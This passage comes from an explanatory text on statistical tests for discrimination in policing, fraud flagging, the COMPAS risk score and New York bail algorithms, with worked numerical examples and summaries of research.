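| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated thresholds differ by a factor of two. For Asian drivers the hit rate is lower than for white drivers, while the thresholds are about the same.

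In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against Black drivers, because the estimated probability of finding contraband at which officers would search was 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues prefer the second result, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search for contraband the officer had seen, which would explain why some searches of Black drivers were unusually successful. They also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research, but this reason is weaker because earlier research is part of what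 the test is supposed to check.

The main weakness is that the data alone do not determine the thresholds. The two situations with red and blue drivers fit the same search and hit rates, and only the model's assumptions about how risk varies across races and departments distinguish between such explanations. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) presents a version fast enough for much larger datasets, but it still infers hidden distributions of risk. The estimates can also mislead if the threshold varies with something related to race. If officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers then, the average threshold for Black drivers will be lower even if officers treat everyone equally at any given hour.

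### Adjusting for risk

With detailed records, a researcher can estimate each person's risk instead of assuming a distribution. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called risk-adjusted regression. The researcher first uses all available information, including race, to predict whether a search would succeed, then compares search rates between groups at the same predicted risk. Finally, the researcher calculates how much the result would change if officers had relied on information missing from the records.

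The more common method puts every recorded variable into one regression and checks whether race still predicts the decision. This can hide discrimination, because some of those variables may be how the discrimination happens. In *Griggs*, adjusting for high-school diplomas would have reduced the racial gap in hiring, but the complaint was that the employer had no good reason to require diplomas. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias.

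Suppose officers stop 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and everyone has a 2% chance of carrying a weapon. Officers write "furtive movements" on the forms of 600 people in A and 300 in B, and frisk only those people. An analyst who adjusts for furtive movements will find no gap between the groups. If the analyst adjusts for risk instead, they will find that officers frisk people in A twice as often as people in B, even though both groups are equally likely to carry a weapon.

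Jung and colleagues examined 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 57% of the Black pedestrians they stopped, 58% of the Hispanic ones and 44% of the white ones, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. Adjusting for all the recorded variables reduced this ratio to about 1.2, while adjusting only for the risk of having a weapon raised it to about 2. The increase makes sense because an estimated 2.7% of the stopped white pedestrians had weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic ones.

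To check the method, the researchers created artificial data in which frisks did not depend on race, but did depend on details that were related to race and only weakly related to risk. In these data, the odds of a frisk at equal risk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. The regression with every variable found almost no gap, which is correct as a measure of the direct effect of race. The risk-adjusted regression recovered the correct figures for the disparity between people who gave officers equal grounds for a frisk.

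Jung and colleagues based their risk predictions on the people whom officers frisked, so the predictions for everyone else could be wrong if officers acted on clues they did not record. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. This is reassuring only about hidden factors of that kind and strength. The choice of what to adjust for can also be political. Someone who thinks high-crime areas justify more frisks of low-risk people may want to adjust for the police precinct. Doing so left the ratio for Black pedestrians at 2.0 and lowered the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6. But if police set a lower standard for frisks in precincts with many minority residents, this adjustment would hide it.

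### Two flawed tests that cannot both be wrong

Most agencies do not keep such detailed records, but many can report search rates and hit rates. Gaebler and Goel (2025) proved in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that these two rates are sometimes enough, provided that the distributions of risk meet one condition.

In their setting, the information available to the officer implies a probability *R* that searching a particular driver would succeed. Officers search a driver in group A if *R* is at least *t*(A), and a driver in group B if *R* is at least *t*(B). Discrimination against A means that *t*(A) is lower than *t*(B).

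The condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. As risk *R* increases, A's share of the stopped drivers at each level of risk must either keep rising or keep falling, though it may stay level for a stretch. For example, the condition holds if A makes up 30% of low-risk drivers, 40% of medium-risk drivers and 60% of high-risk drivers, but fails if the shares are 50%, 30% and 50%. It is likely to hold when officers find the two groups about equally hard to judge.

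If the condition holds, and officers search A more often than B but find contraband in a smaller share of their searches of A, the proposition implies that *t*(A) is lower than *t*(B). In other words, when the condition holds and the benchmark and outcome tests both indicate discrimination against A, they are correct.

The proof uses two consequences of the condition. For any risk cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above the cutoff as the other group, and those members have at least as high an average risk as the other group's members above the cutoff.

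Now suppose that officers do not discriminate against A, so *t*(A) is equal to or higher than *t*(B). There are two cases.

- **A has the lower base rate.** If officers used *t*(A) for everyone, they would search B at least as often as A. Their actual threshold for B is the same or lower, which can only add searches of B. They therefore do not search A more often, and the benchmark test does not point to discrimination against A.
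- **A has the higher base rate.** If officers used *t*(A) for everyone, the hit rate would be at least as high in A as in B. Lowering the threshold for B can only add drivers with less risk than those already searched, which reduces B's hit rate or leaves it unchanged. A's hit rate is therefore not lower, and the outcome test does not point to discrimination against A.

If the officers don't discriminate against A, at least one of the tests must show no discrimination against A. An auditor doesn't need to know which group carries contraband more often, so parties who disagree about that still have to accept the result.

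They can still disagree about whether the condition holds. Gaebler and Goel give a counterexample in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of red applicants, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of blue applicants, of whom 67% repay. Because blue applicants are approved less often and repay more often, both tests suggest that the bank holds them to a higher standard, although it uses the same threshold for everyone. Repayment is easier to predict in the blue group, where more applicants are either very safe or very risky. The blue share of applicants is high at both ends of the risk scale and low in the middle, which breaks the condition. The second situation with red and blue drivers breaks it in the same way, and there the combined test would identify the wrong group as the victim.

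Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in four sets of data: applicants to an online lender, defendants awaiting trial in Florida, pedestrians stopped in New York, and law students who later took the bar exam. In each case they estimated risk and calculated one group's share of the people at each tenth of the risk scale. The shares generally rose or fell steadily, with some exceptions. This evidence is useful but indirect, because the condition concerns risk as the decision-maker could have judged it, and the researchers had only some of the decision-maker's information. If an officer can read one group's behaviour better than another's, the condition could fail without the data showing it.

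They then simulated decisions using these distributions and every combination of thresholds for the two groups. When the combined test gave an answer, it was almost always correct, even though the condition held only approximately. The outcome test alone often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. The results were similar when decisions became gradually more likely as risk rose, instead of switching at a sharp threshold. Real officers' decisions can be far from a sharp threshold. In New York, Jung and colleagues found that officers frisked even the lowest-risk pedestrians more than 40% of the time.

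In exchange for this accuracy, the combined test is often inconclusive, especially when base rates are far apart. The benefits agency's tool with separate cutoffs had a harsher threshold for B, but the test is inconclusive because A had both the higher flag rate (20% against 10%) and the higher hit rate (60% against 30%).

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

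The researchers could not check the condition in the California data, and some results for individual agencies may be due to chance. An agency could qualify with 1,000 stops of each group, and if it searched 5% of them, its hit rate for each group would come from only 50 searches. But chance would produce errors in both directions, and almost no agencies appeared to discriminate against white people. The statewide pattern is therefore more convincing than the result for any one agency. The test does not measure the size of the double standard or cover the decision to stop someone.

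### One published cut-off

With an AI system, the threshold may be public. Suppose the benefits agency's tool gives everyone a fraud score from 0 to 100 and flags anyone who scores 60 or more. Auditors don't need to estimate whether both groups face the same score threshold, because the tool uses 60 for everyone.

The double standard can still exist if a score of 60 means a different risk in each group. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies one cut-off to scores that underestimate how often one group repays. The bank then requires a higher true probability of repayment from that group, even if nobody intended it. An audit of such a model therefore needs to check calibration, meaning whether people with the same score turn out to have the same risk whatever their group.

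A model's threshold is easier to test than a police officer's. Officers do not record how suspicious they were, and researchers can study marginal cases in human decisions only in special circumstances, such as when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A model records a score for everyone, so an auditor can look directly at the people just above the cut-off.

| | Group A | Group B |
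|---|---|---|
| Flagged with scores of 60 to 64 | 150 | 40 |
| Fraud among them | 60 (40%) | 12 (30%) |
| Flagged with scores of 65 or more | 50 | 60 |
| Fraud among them | 30 (60%) | 36 (60%) |
| All flagged people | 200 | 100 |
| Fraud among them | 90 (45%) | 48 (48%) |

If each group has 1,000 people, the tool flags A twice as often as B, and its flags are right slightly less often in A. The combined test would indicate discrimination against A. Near the cut-off, however, the tool flags people in B at 30% risk and people in A at 40%, so the double standard is against B. An auditor with access to the scores should use them instead of the overall rates.

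The comparison needs outcomes only for flagged people, as long as the agency investigates all of them or a random sample of them. If caseworkers pursue only the flags they find convincing, the outcomes will depend on their choices as well as on the tool. Small samples can also make the estimates imprecise. With 100 people from one group just above the cut-off and a true fraud rate of 40%, the estimated rate could be off by ten percentage points.

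A score can be calibrated and still be unfair if it ignores information that would distinguish between people. Redlining worked this way, with American banks rejecting mortgage applicants from minority neighbourhoods whatever their own finances. Suppose that half the residents of a neighbourhood have a 2% risk of fraud and half have an 18% risk, and that a tool gives them all a score of 10%. The score is right on average, so it passes a calibration test. With a cut-off of 8%, the tool flags everyone, including the people at 2%, whom it would not have flagged if it had used their individual records.

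All these methods also depend on accurate outcomes. If officers search one group less thoroughly, they will record too few finds for it, which can hide a difference in hit rates, just as uneven enforcement hid the excess in the fraud example. A model trained on those records would learn the same error, and a calibration test that used them would not reveal it. Gaebler and Goel think police probably record contraband accurately in most cases, since officers either find something or they don't. The outcomes used to test criminal risk scores, usually new arrests, are harder to defend.

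## COMPAS: when arrests stand in for crimes

An officer who searches a car learns at once whether it contains contraband, but a judge who releases a defendant may wait years to learn whether the defendant commits another crime, and usually finds out only if police make an arrest. American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release, and one of the most popular is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), told users that the main score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". Auditors cannot observe offences, so they have measured new arrests instead.

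### What ProPublica measured in Broward County

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and it explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained all the scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the pretrial scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets did not count. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more (medium or high risk) as a prediction of reoffending. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, but not for defendants who stayed in jail.

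| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it had not flagged. ProPublica's case rested on these two rows. Northpointe replied that the right measure was predictive value, the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. Predictive value, the equivalent of the hit rate in police searches, was about the same for both races. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that at each score the rate of new arrests was about the same for both races.

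Predictive value matters to a judge, who has to interpret a score. ProPublica answered that the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals see it differently. Someone who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

The gap does not depend on the details of ProPublica's analysis. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found large gaps at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious problem, an error in building the dataset that raised the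 overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the predictive values, but it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that a tool with equal predictive value for two groups cannot also have equal error rates if the groups' base rates differ. Suppose that a share *p* of a group reoffends. A tool with false negative rate FNR correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. If a share PPV of its flags are right, it makes (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every right one. The wrong flags all fall on the 1 − *p* who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is:

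FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, its false positive rate in a group where half reoffend is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%. In a group where 40% reoffend, the rate is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 29%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in *p*, the share of each group that reoffends.

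Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to:

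*y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, meaning that the tool predicts perfectly. An imperfect tool can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal. Equal base rates don't guarantee that it will, and one way to meet the conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is useless to a judge.

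An auditor who wants equal error rates therefore has to accept unequal predictive values, for example by using a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping predictive values equal, would raise their false negative rate to about 70%.

The mathematics does not determine which measure matters. False positive rates, like hit rates, are subject to inframarginality, so a group with more people at moderately high risk will have a higher false positive rate even if the court applies the same threshold to everyone. ProPublica's figures are good evidence that mistakes burdened Black defendants more, but weak evidence that COMPAS applied a different standard to them.

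### Comparing COMPAS with equally accurate models

One way past this argument is to ask whether another tool could have predicted as well with smaller gaps. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, used ProPublica's data to search for such tools. They considered models that use only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and kept those whose average prediction error on the training data was at most 1% higher than COMPAS's. They then used an algorithm to find the models in this set with the smallest and largest racial gaps. The figures below are the average prediction for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants, in percentage points.

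| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Those with a new arrest | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Those without a new arrest | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of these models on all three measures, so people who disagree about which measure is right can still agree that it did worse than it needed to. Among defendants with a new arrest, its gap was clearly larger than the best alternative's, but the difference from the worst alternative's was small relative to the sampling error. The comparison resembles the search for an equally effective alternative in disparate-impact law.

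This only partly vindicates ProPublica. The smallest gaps in the last two rows are still above zero, so no model in the set treated Black and white defendants with the same outcome alike. The set contains only simple models, and a richer model might do better. More importantly, "equally accurate" here means equally good at predicting arrests.

### When police miss more offenders in one group

So far, *p* has come from arrest records. Chouldechova pointed out that, by the FBI's figures, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without being caught. Uneven enforcement would then distort the recorded base rates, as it did in the fraud example.

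Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 40% of whom reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in A and 45% of those in B. Arrest records will show reoffending rates of 24% and 18%. Now suppose a tool treats the groups identically, flagging 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 120 of the 600 other people in each. If a reoffender's chance of arrest does not depend on the score, an auditor who relies on arrests will find the following.

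| | Truth, both groups | Records, group A | Records, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 24% | 18% |
| Predictive value | 67% | 40% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 28% | 31% |

The tool now looks biased against B, because its flags seem less reliable there. The false positive rates are too high in both groups, since the auditor counts uncaught offenders as innocent. The false negative rate is still accurate only because police caught the same share of flagged and unflagged offenders. If they had arrested 180 of the flagged offenders in A and 60 of the unflagged ones, total arrests there would still be 240, but the recorded false negative rate would be 25%.

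A developer might respond by recalibrating the tool to the arrest records, so that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of arrest in both groups. That score would correspond to a 50% chance of offending in A (0.30 ÷ 0.60) and 67% in B (0.30 ÷ 0.45). A court that used it as the cut-off for both groups would still be applying a stricter standard to A.

### How much hidden crime would change the findings

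*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates how many uncaught offenders it would take to overturn the findings about COMPAS. It assumes that police arrested nobody wrongly and, to simplify the presentation, that the records for Black defendants were complete. The only unknown is then α, the share of white defendants who reoffended without being caught. The method reports every result possible for a given α, an approach called partial identification.

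Setting α at 12% makes the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. Of every 1,000 white defendants in ProPublica's data, 606 had no new arrest, of whom COMPAS had flagged 142 and cleared 464. At this α, 120 of the 606 would be hidden reoffenders. If COMPAS had flagged all 120, it would have wrongly flagged only 22 of the 486 people who truly did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%. If it had flagged none of the 120, it would have wrongly flagged 142 of the 486, or 29%. The false negative rate would likewise be between 37% and 60%. Black defendants had a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 28%, so both gaps would remain even if the two groups reoffended equally often.

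At least one of the gaps would be wider than ProPublica reported. The white false positive rate moves towards the Black rate only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the white false negative rate does so only if COMPAS flagged more than 52%. These conditions cannot both be true, and if the share flagged is between 23% and 52%, both gaps widen. This undermines a popular defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal base rates.

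Northpointe's side of the argument is more fragile. With α at 12%, flags would be more reliable for white defendants than for Black defendants if COMPAS had flagged more than about 11% of the hidden reoffenders. COMPAS could fail one standard calibration test with α as low as 4%, and at 7% it would fail however the hidden reoffenders were distributed. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders, fewer than one in a hundred white defendants, were enough to make it fail.

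The figure of 20 is a worst case. It assumes that all 20 hidden reoffenders had a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races was already largest. That many would make the difference statistically significant, but not necessarily large. When the researchers limited how many reoffenders could be hidden at each score, the number needed rose to 30.

Accounting for hidden crime can also make a tool look better. The same researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. If police had missed 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended, the score could have passed the same test. In both states, then, whether the tool appears well calibrated depends on a difference in detection that would be very hard to rule out.

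*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeats part of this analysis, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make such analyses dangerously misleading. The researchers' assumption that police miss more white offenders than Black ones needs particular scrutiny, because for some crimes the evidence suggests the opposite.

### Whether arrests track offending

Many researchers prefer to test risk scores on violent crime because they assume police have less discretion about whom to arrest for it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues checked this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

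| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, arrest records therefore understate the share of offenders who are Black. Much of the difference in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Each area's police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produced a 15-point gap, another case of Simpson's paradox.

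The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may be less willing to help with investigations. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their data. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the direction of the racial difference varied by type of incident, so they drew no conclusion about the effect of race itself.

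These figures cannot be used directly in an audit of COMPAS. Florida was not among the 16 states, and differences between cities matter less when all the defendants come from one county. The records omit crimes that nobody reported to police. They also give the chance of arrest for each crime, while COMPAS audits count anyone with at least one new arrest as a reoffender. Someone who commits three crimes, each with an independent 42% chance of arrest, has about an 80% chance of being counted. Frequent offenders are therefore much less likely to be missed than people who offend once.

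The evidence for over-arrest of Black people is strongest for drug crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An auditor might therefore need to correct the records in opposite directions for different offences. A single label such as "any new arrest" combines these errors, so the overall bias depends on the mix of crimes.

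### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Surveys can be used to estimate a base rate without relying on the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used one to test predictive policing, in which software chooses places for extra patrols. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere.

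Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a vendor of predictive policing software, for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. Once these discoveries were added to the data, the algorithm rated the same places as increasingly likely to have the most crime. The simulation shows how such a feedback loop would work, but it is not evidence that one occurred, because the researchers chose the 20% figure themselves.

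In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because surveys provide an independent check on it, and that any model trained on uneven records would have the same problem. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for police. It also describes a later study in Los Angeles by PredPol's founders, who found about the same rate of arrests of people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That result suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been reproducing the skew in the same records.

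The harder objection is that a survey of drug users may measure the wrong thing. Burns, Caulkins and colleagues (2013), in *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, examined the 2011 edition of the survey that Lum and Isaac used. Black respondents made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users and 23% of the users who reported a drug arrest, but they made 24% of the purchases. If we calculate the excess from odds, as for traffic stops, it is about 2 when arrests are compared with users and slightly below 1 when they are compared with purchases. Purchases may be the better comparison if buying is what exposes people to arrest, but it is uncertain how far that is true. Adjusting for purchases will also hide any decision by police to concentrate on the places where Black people buy.

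Household surveys also miss people, including homeless people and prisoners, according to research reviewed in *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* (Johnson, 2014). One comparison found that 5.5% of people in households used drugs weekly, compared with 36.5% of people in settings such as treatment centres and the criminal justice system. Some studies found that Black respondents were more likely to skip questions about drugs, though another found no difference.

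These errors could plausibly account for a factor of two. If Black residents committed drug crimes at twice the rate of white residents, patrols that targeted them at twice the rate would be proportionate, and counting purchases instead of users produces a ratio of about that size. But nobody has proposed a survey error that could explain 200 times as many arrests in two neighbourhoods. The estimates assume that drug crime happens where users live, so open-air dealing might explain part of the difference, but about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The survey is good evidence that the police records exaggerate how concentrated drug crime is, but much weaker evidence about the exact racial gap.

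### Labels an auditor can check

Some labels can be corrected. For *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) recorded 112 Indian students speaking English and tested speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words the software substitutes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in a human transcript, which serves as the label. When experienced freelancers wrote the transcripts, all three products seemed to perform much worse for rural speakers than for urban ones.

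The research team then checked the transcripts against the recordings. The transcribers, who lived in cities, had been tidying up the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. When the software correctly reproduced a missing article or wrong preposition, the comparison counted it as a mistake. After the team restored what the students had said, including fillers and unfinished words, the gap between rural and urban speakers disappeared.

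The sample was small, and the result does not mean that other reported gaps in speech recognition are false. It does suggest that auditors should recheck a random sample of labels from each group, and recheck all of them only if the error rates differ. Mishra and Gorana could recheck labels because they had the recordings. No comparable record exists of the crimes that released defendants committed without being caught, so an auditor of COMPAS can only report how the findings would change under different assumptions about those crimes.

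## New York bail: when outcomes are seen only for those released

Audits of COMPAS rely on new arrests among defendants who were not in custody. Nobody can observe what defendants jailed until trial would have done if a judge had released them, which is called the selective labels problem. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) shows how to audit a bail algorithm despite this problem. The researchers built the algorithm themselves, modeling it on real pretrial tools, and no court had used it. They calculated what it would have recommended for people arraigned in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013.

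The algorithm is a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees to predict pretrial misconduct, meaning that a released defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested for a new crime. It uses the current charge and the defendant's criminal history, but not race, ethnicity or gender. It recommends release for everyone below a risk threshold, which the researchers set to release 73% of defendants, the same share that the city's judges released.

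### Why released defendants are not enough

If an auditor compares only released defendants, the judges' decisions affect the result. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, and that the algorithm recommends release for 50 in each group. Judges release everyone the algorithm recommends releasing, plus 40 of the remaining white defendants and 10 of the remaining Black defendants. Among released defendants who commit misconduct, the algorithm recommended release for 50 of 90 white people (56%) and 50 of 60 Black people (83%). The algorithm seems to favour Black defendants, although it treats the groups identically, because judges jailed 40 of the Black defendants it would have detained but only 10 of the white ones.

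*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this kind of comparison naive and considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. But a model trained only on released people may be wrong about detained people if judges acted on something the records omit, such as a defendant's behaviour at the hearing.

### Defendants with the same potential for misconduct

Arnold and colleagues compare white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, which is simply whether they would commit misconduct if released. Among defendants who would, the researchers subtract the share of Black defendants recommended for release from the share of white defendants. They do the same among defendants who would not, and average the two gaps:

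overall gap = *m* × (gap among those who would) + (1 − *m*) × (gap among those who would not)

Here *m* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. A positive result means that the algorithm disadvantages Black defendants.

This measures total disparity, so it includes any disadvantage that reaches the algorithm through criminal records. It does not show that the algorithm applies different risk thresholds to the two groups because, as with COMPAS, a difference in base rates can produce a gap under a single threshold.

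### Four unknown numbers

The algorithm makes a recommendation for everyone, so the auditor knows *t*, the share of each group it would release. Two further numbers are unknown for each group:

- μ, the share who would commit misconduct if released;
- ρ, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release.

Statisticians call μ a mean and ρ a second moment, because ρ is the average of two variables multiplied together. With these numbers, the auditor can calculate how often the algorithm recommends release for each kind of defendant:

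rate among those who would commit misconduct = ρ ÷ μ

rate among those who would not = (*t* − ρ) ÷ (1 − μ)

The second formula works because the algorithm would release a share *t* of the group, which consists of the share ρ of the group who would be released and commit misconduct and the share *t* − ρ who would be released and not commit it. With two groups, the auditor needs only four unknown averages and does not have to work out what any particular detained person would have done.

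### An imagined judge who releases everyone

If a court released a random sample of defendants, the auditor could measure all four numbers directly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) approximates random release using the way New York assigns judges. According to the paper, judges rotate through day and night shifts in each county's courthouse, and defendants usually come before a judge soon after arrest. Police, lawyers and defendants can hardly predict who will be sitting. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

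A judge who released everyone would reveal the true misconduct rate, μ. No judge does this, so the researchers extrapolate from judges who release only some defendants. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants see misconduct rates of 31%, 34% and 37% among those they release. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 40% for μ.

The researchers estimate ρ the same way. For each judge, they calculate the share of released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released, then extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. They do this separately for each race, using local linear regression, which gives more weight to judges with release rates closer to 100%.

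### A gap of eight points

The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. The first two rows below are published estimates, and the others follow from the formulas.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release recommended, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
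| Release recommended, among those who would not | 85% | 83% |

For defendants who would commit misconduct, the calculation is 0.226 ÷ 0.346 for white defendants and 0.213 ÷ 0.436 for Black defendants. The last row also requires *t*. The groups are about equal in size, so an average release rate of 73% and a raw gap of 10.4 percentage points imply that the algorithm would release about 78% of white defendants and 68% of Black defendants.

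Arnold and colleagues report an overall gap of 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap. The rates in the table give a weighted average of about 8 points. Before rounding, the gap is about 16.5 points among the 39% of defendants who would commit misconduct and 2.5 points among the other 61%.

Most of the disparity therefore comes from defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm recommends releasing white defendants in this group much more often than Black ones, and only this gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, there is much weaker evidence that the algorithm recommends jail more often for Black defendants than for white ones, a disparity closer to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

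A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points even though it did not use race as an input. The judges' decisions had a smaller gap, 4.2 points, by the same measure and with the same estimated misconduct rates.

Using only released defendants would have lowered the 7.9-point estimate by 1.2 points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that selective labels could have distorted the New York result only slightly. That is reassuring for bail, where judges release most people, but it is weak evidence about an agency that investigates only a tenth of its cases.

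### How well the assumptions hold

If judges were assigned at random, lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was. Under random assignment, a relationship at least as strong as the one they found would occur by chance about 30% of the time for white defendants and 10% of the time for Black defendants. Neither result is good evidence against random assignment, though the result for Black defendants gives more reason to doubt it.

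Assignment is near-random only within a courtroom and shift, so the researchers adjust for place and time. The adjustment assumes that a judge who is lenient in one courtroom would be similarly lenient in another. When they relaxed this assumption, their estimates of the judges' own gap stayed about the same but became too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This assumption would fail if, for example, the amount of bail a judge set changed how a released defendant behaved. The researchers say this cannot be tested, but cite studies that found no such effect.

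The extrapolation is harder to defend because it concerns defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. The estimates depend on the shape of the line used to extrapolate.

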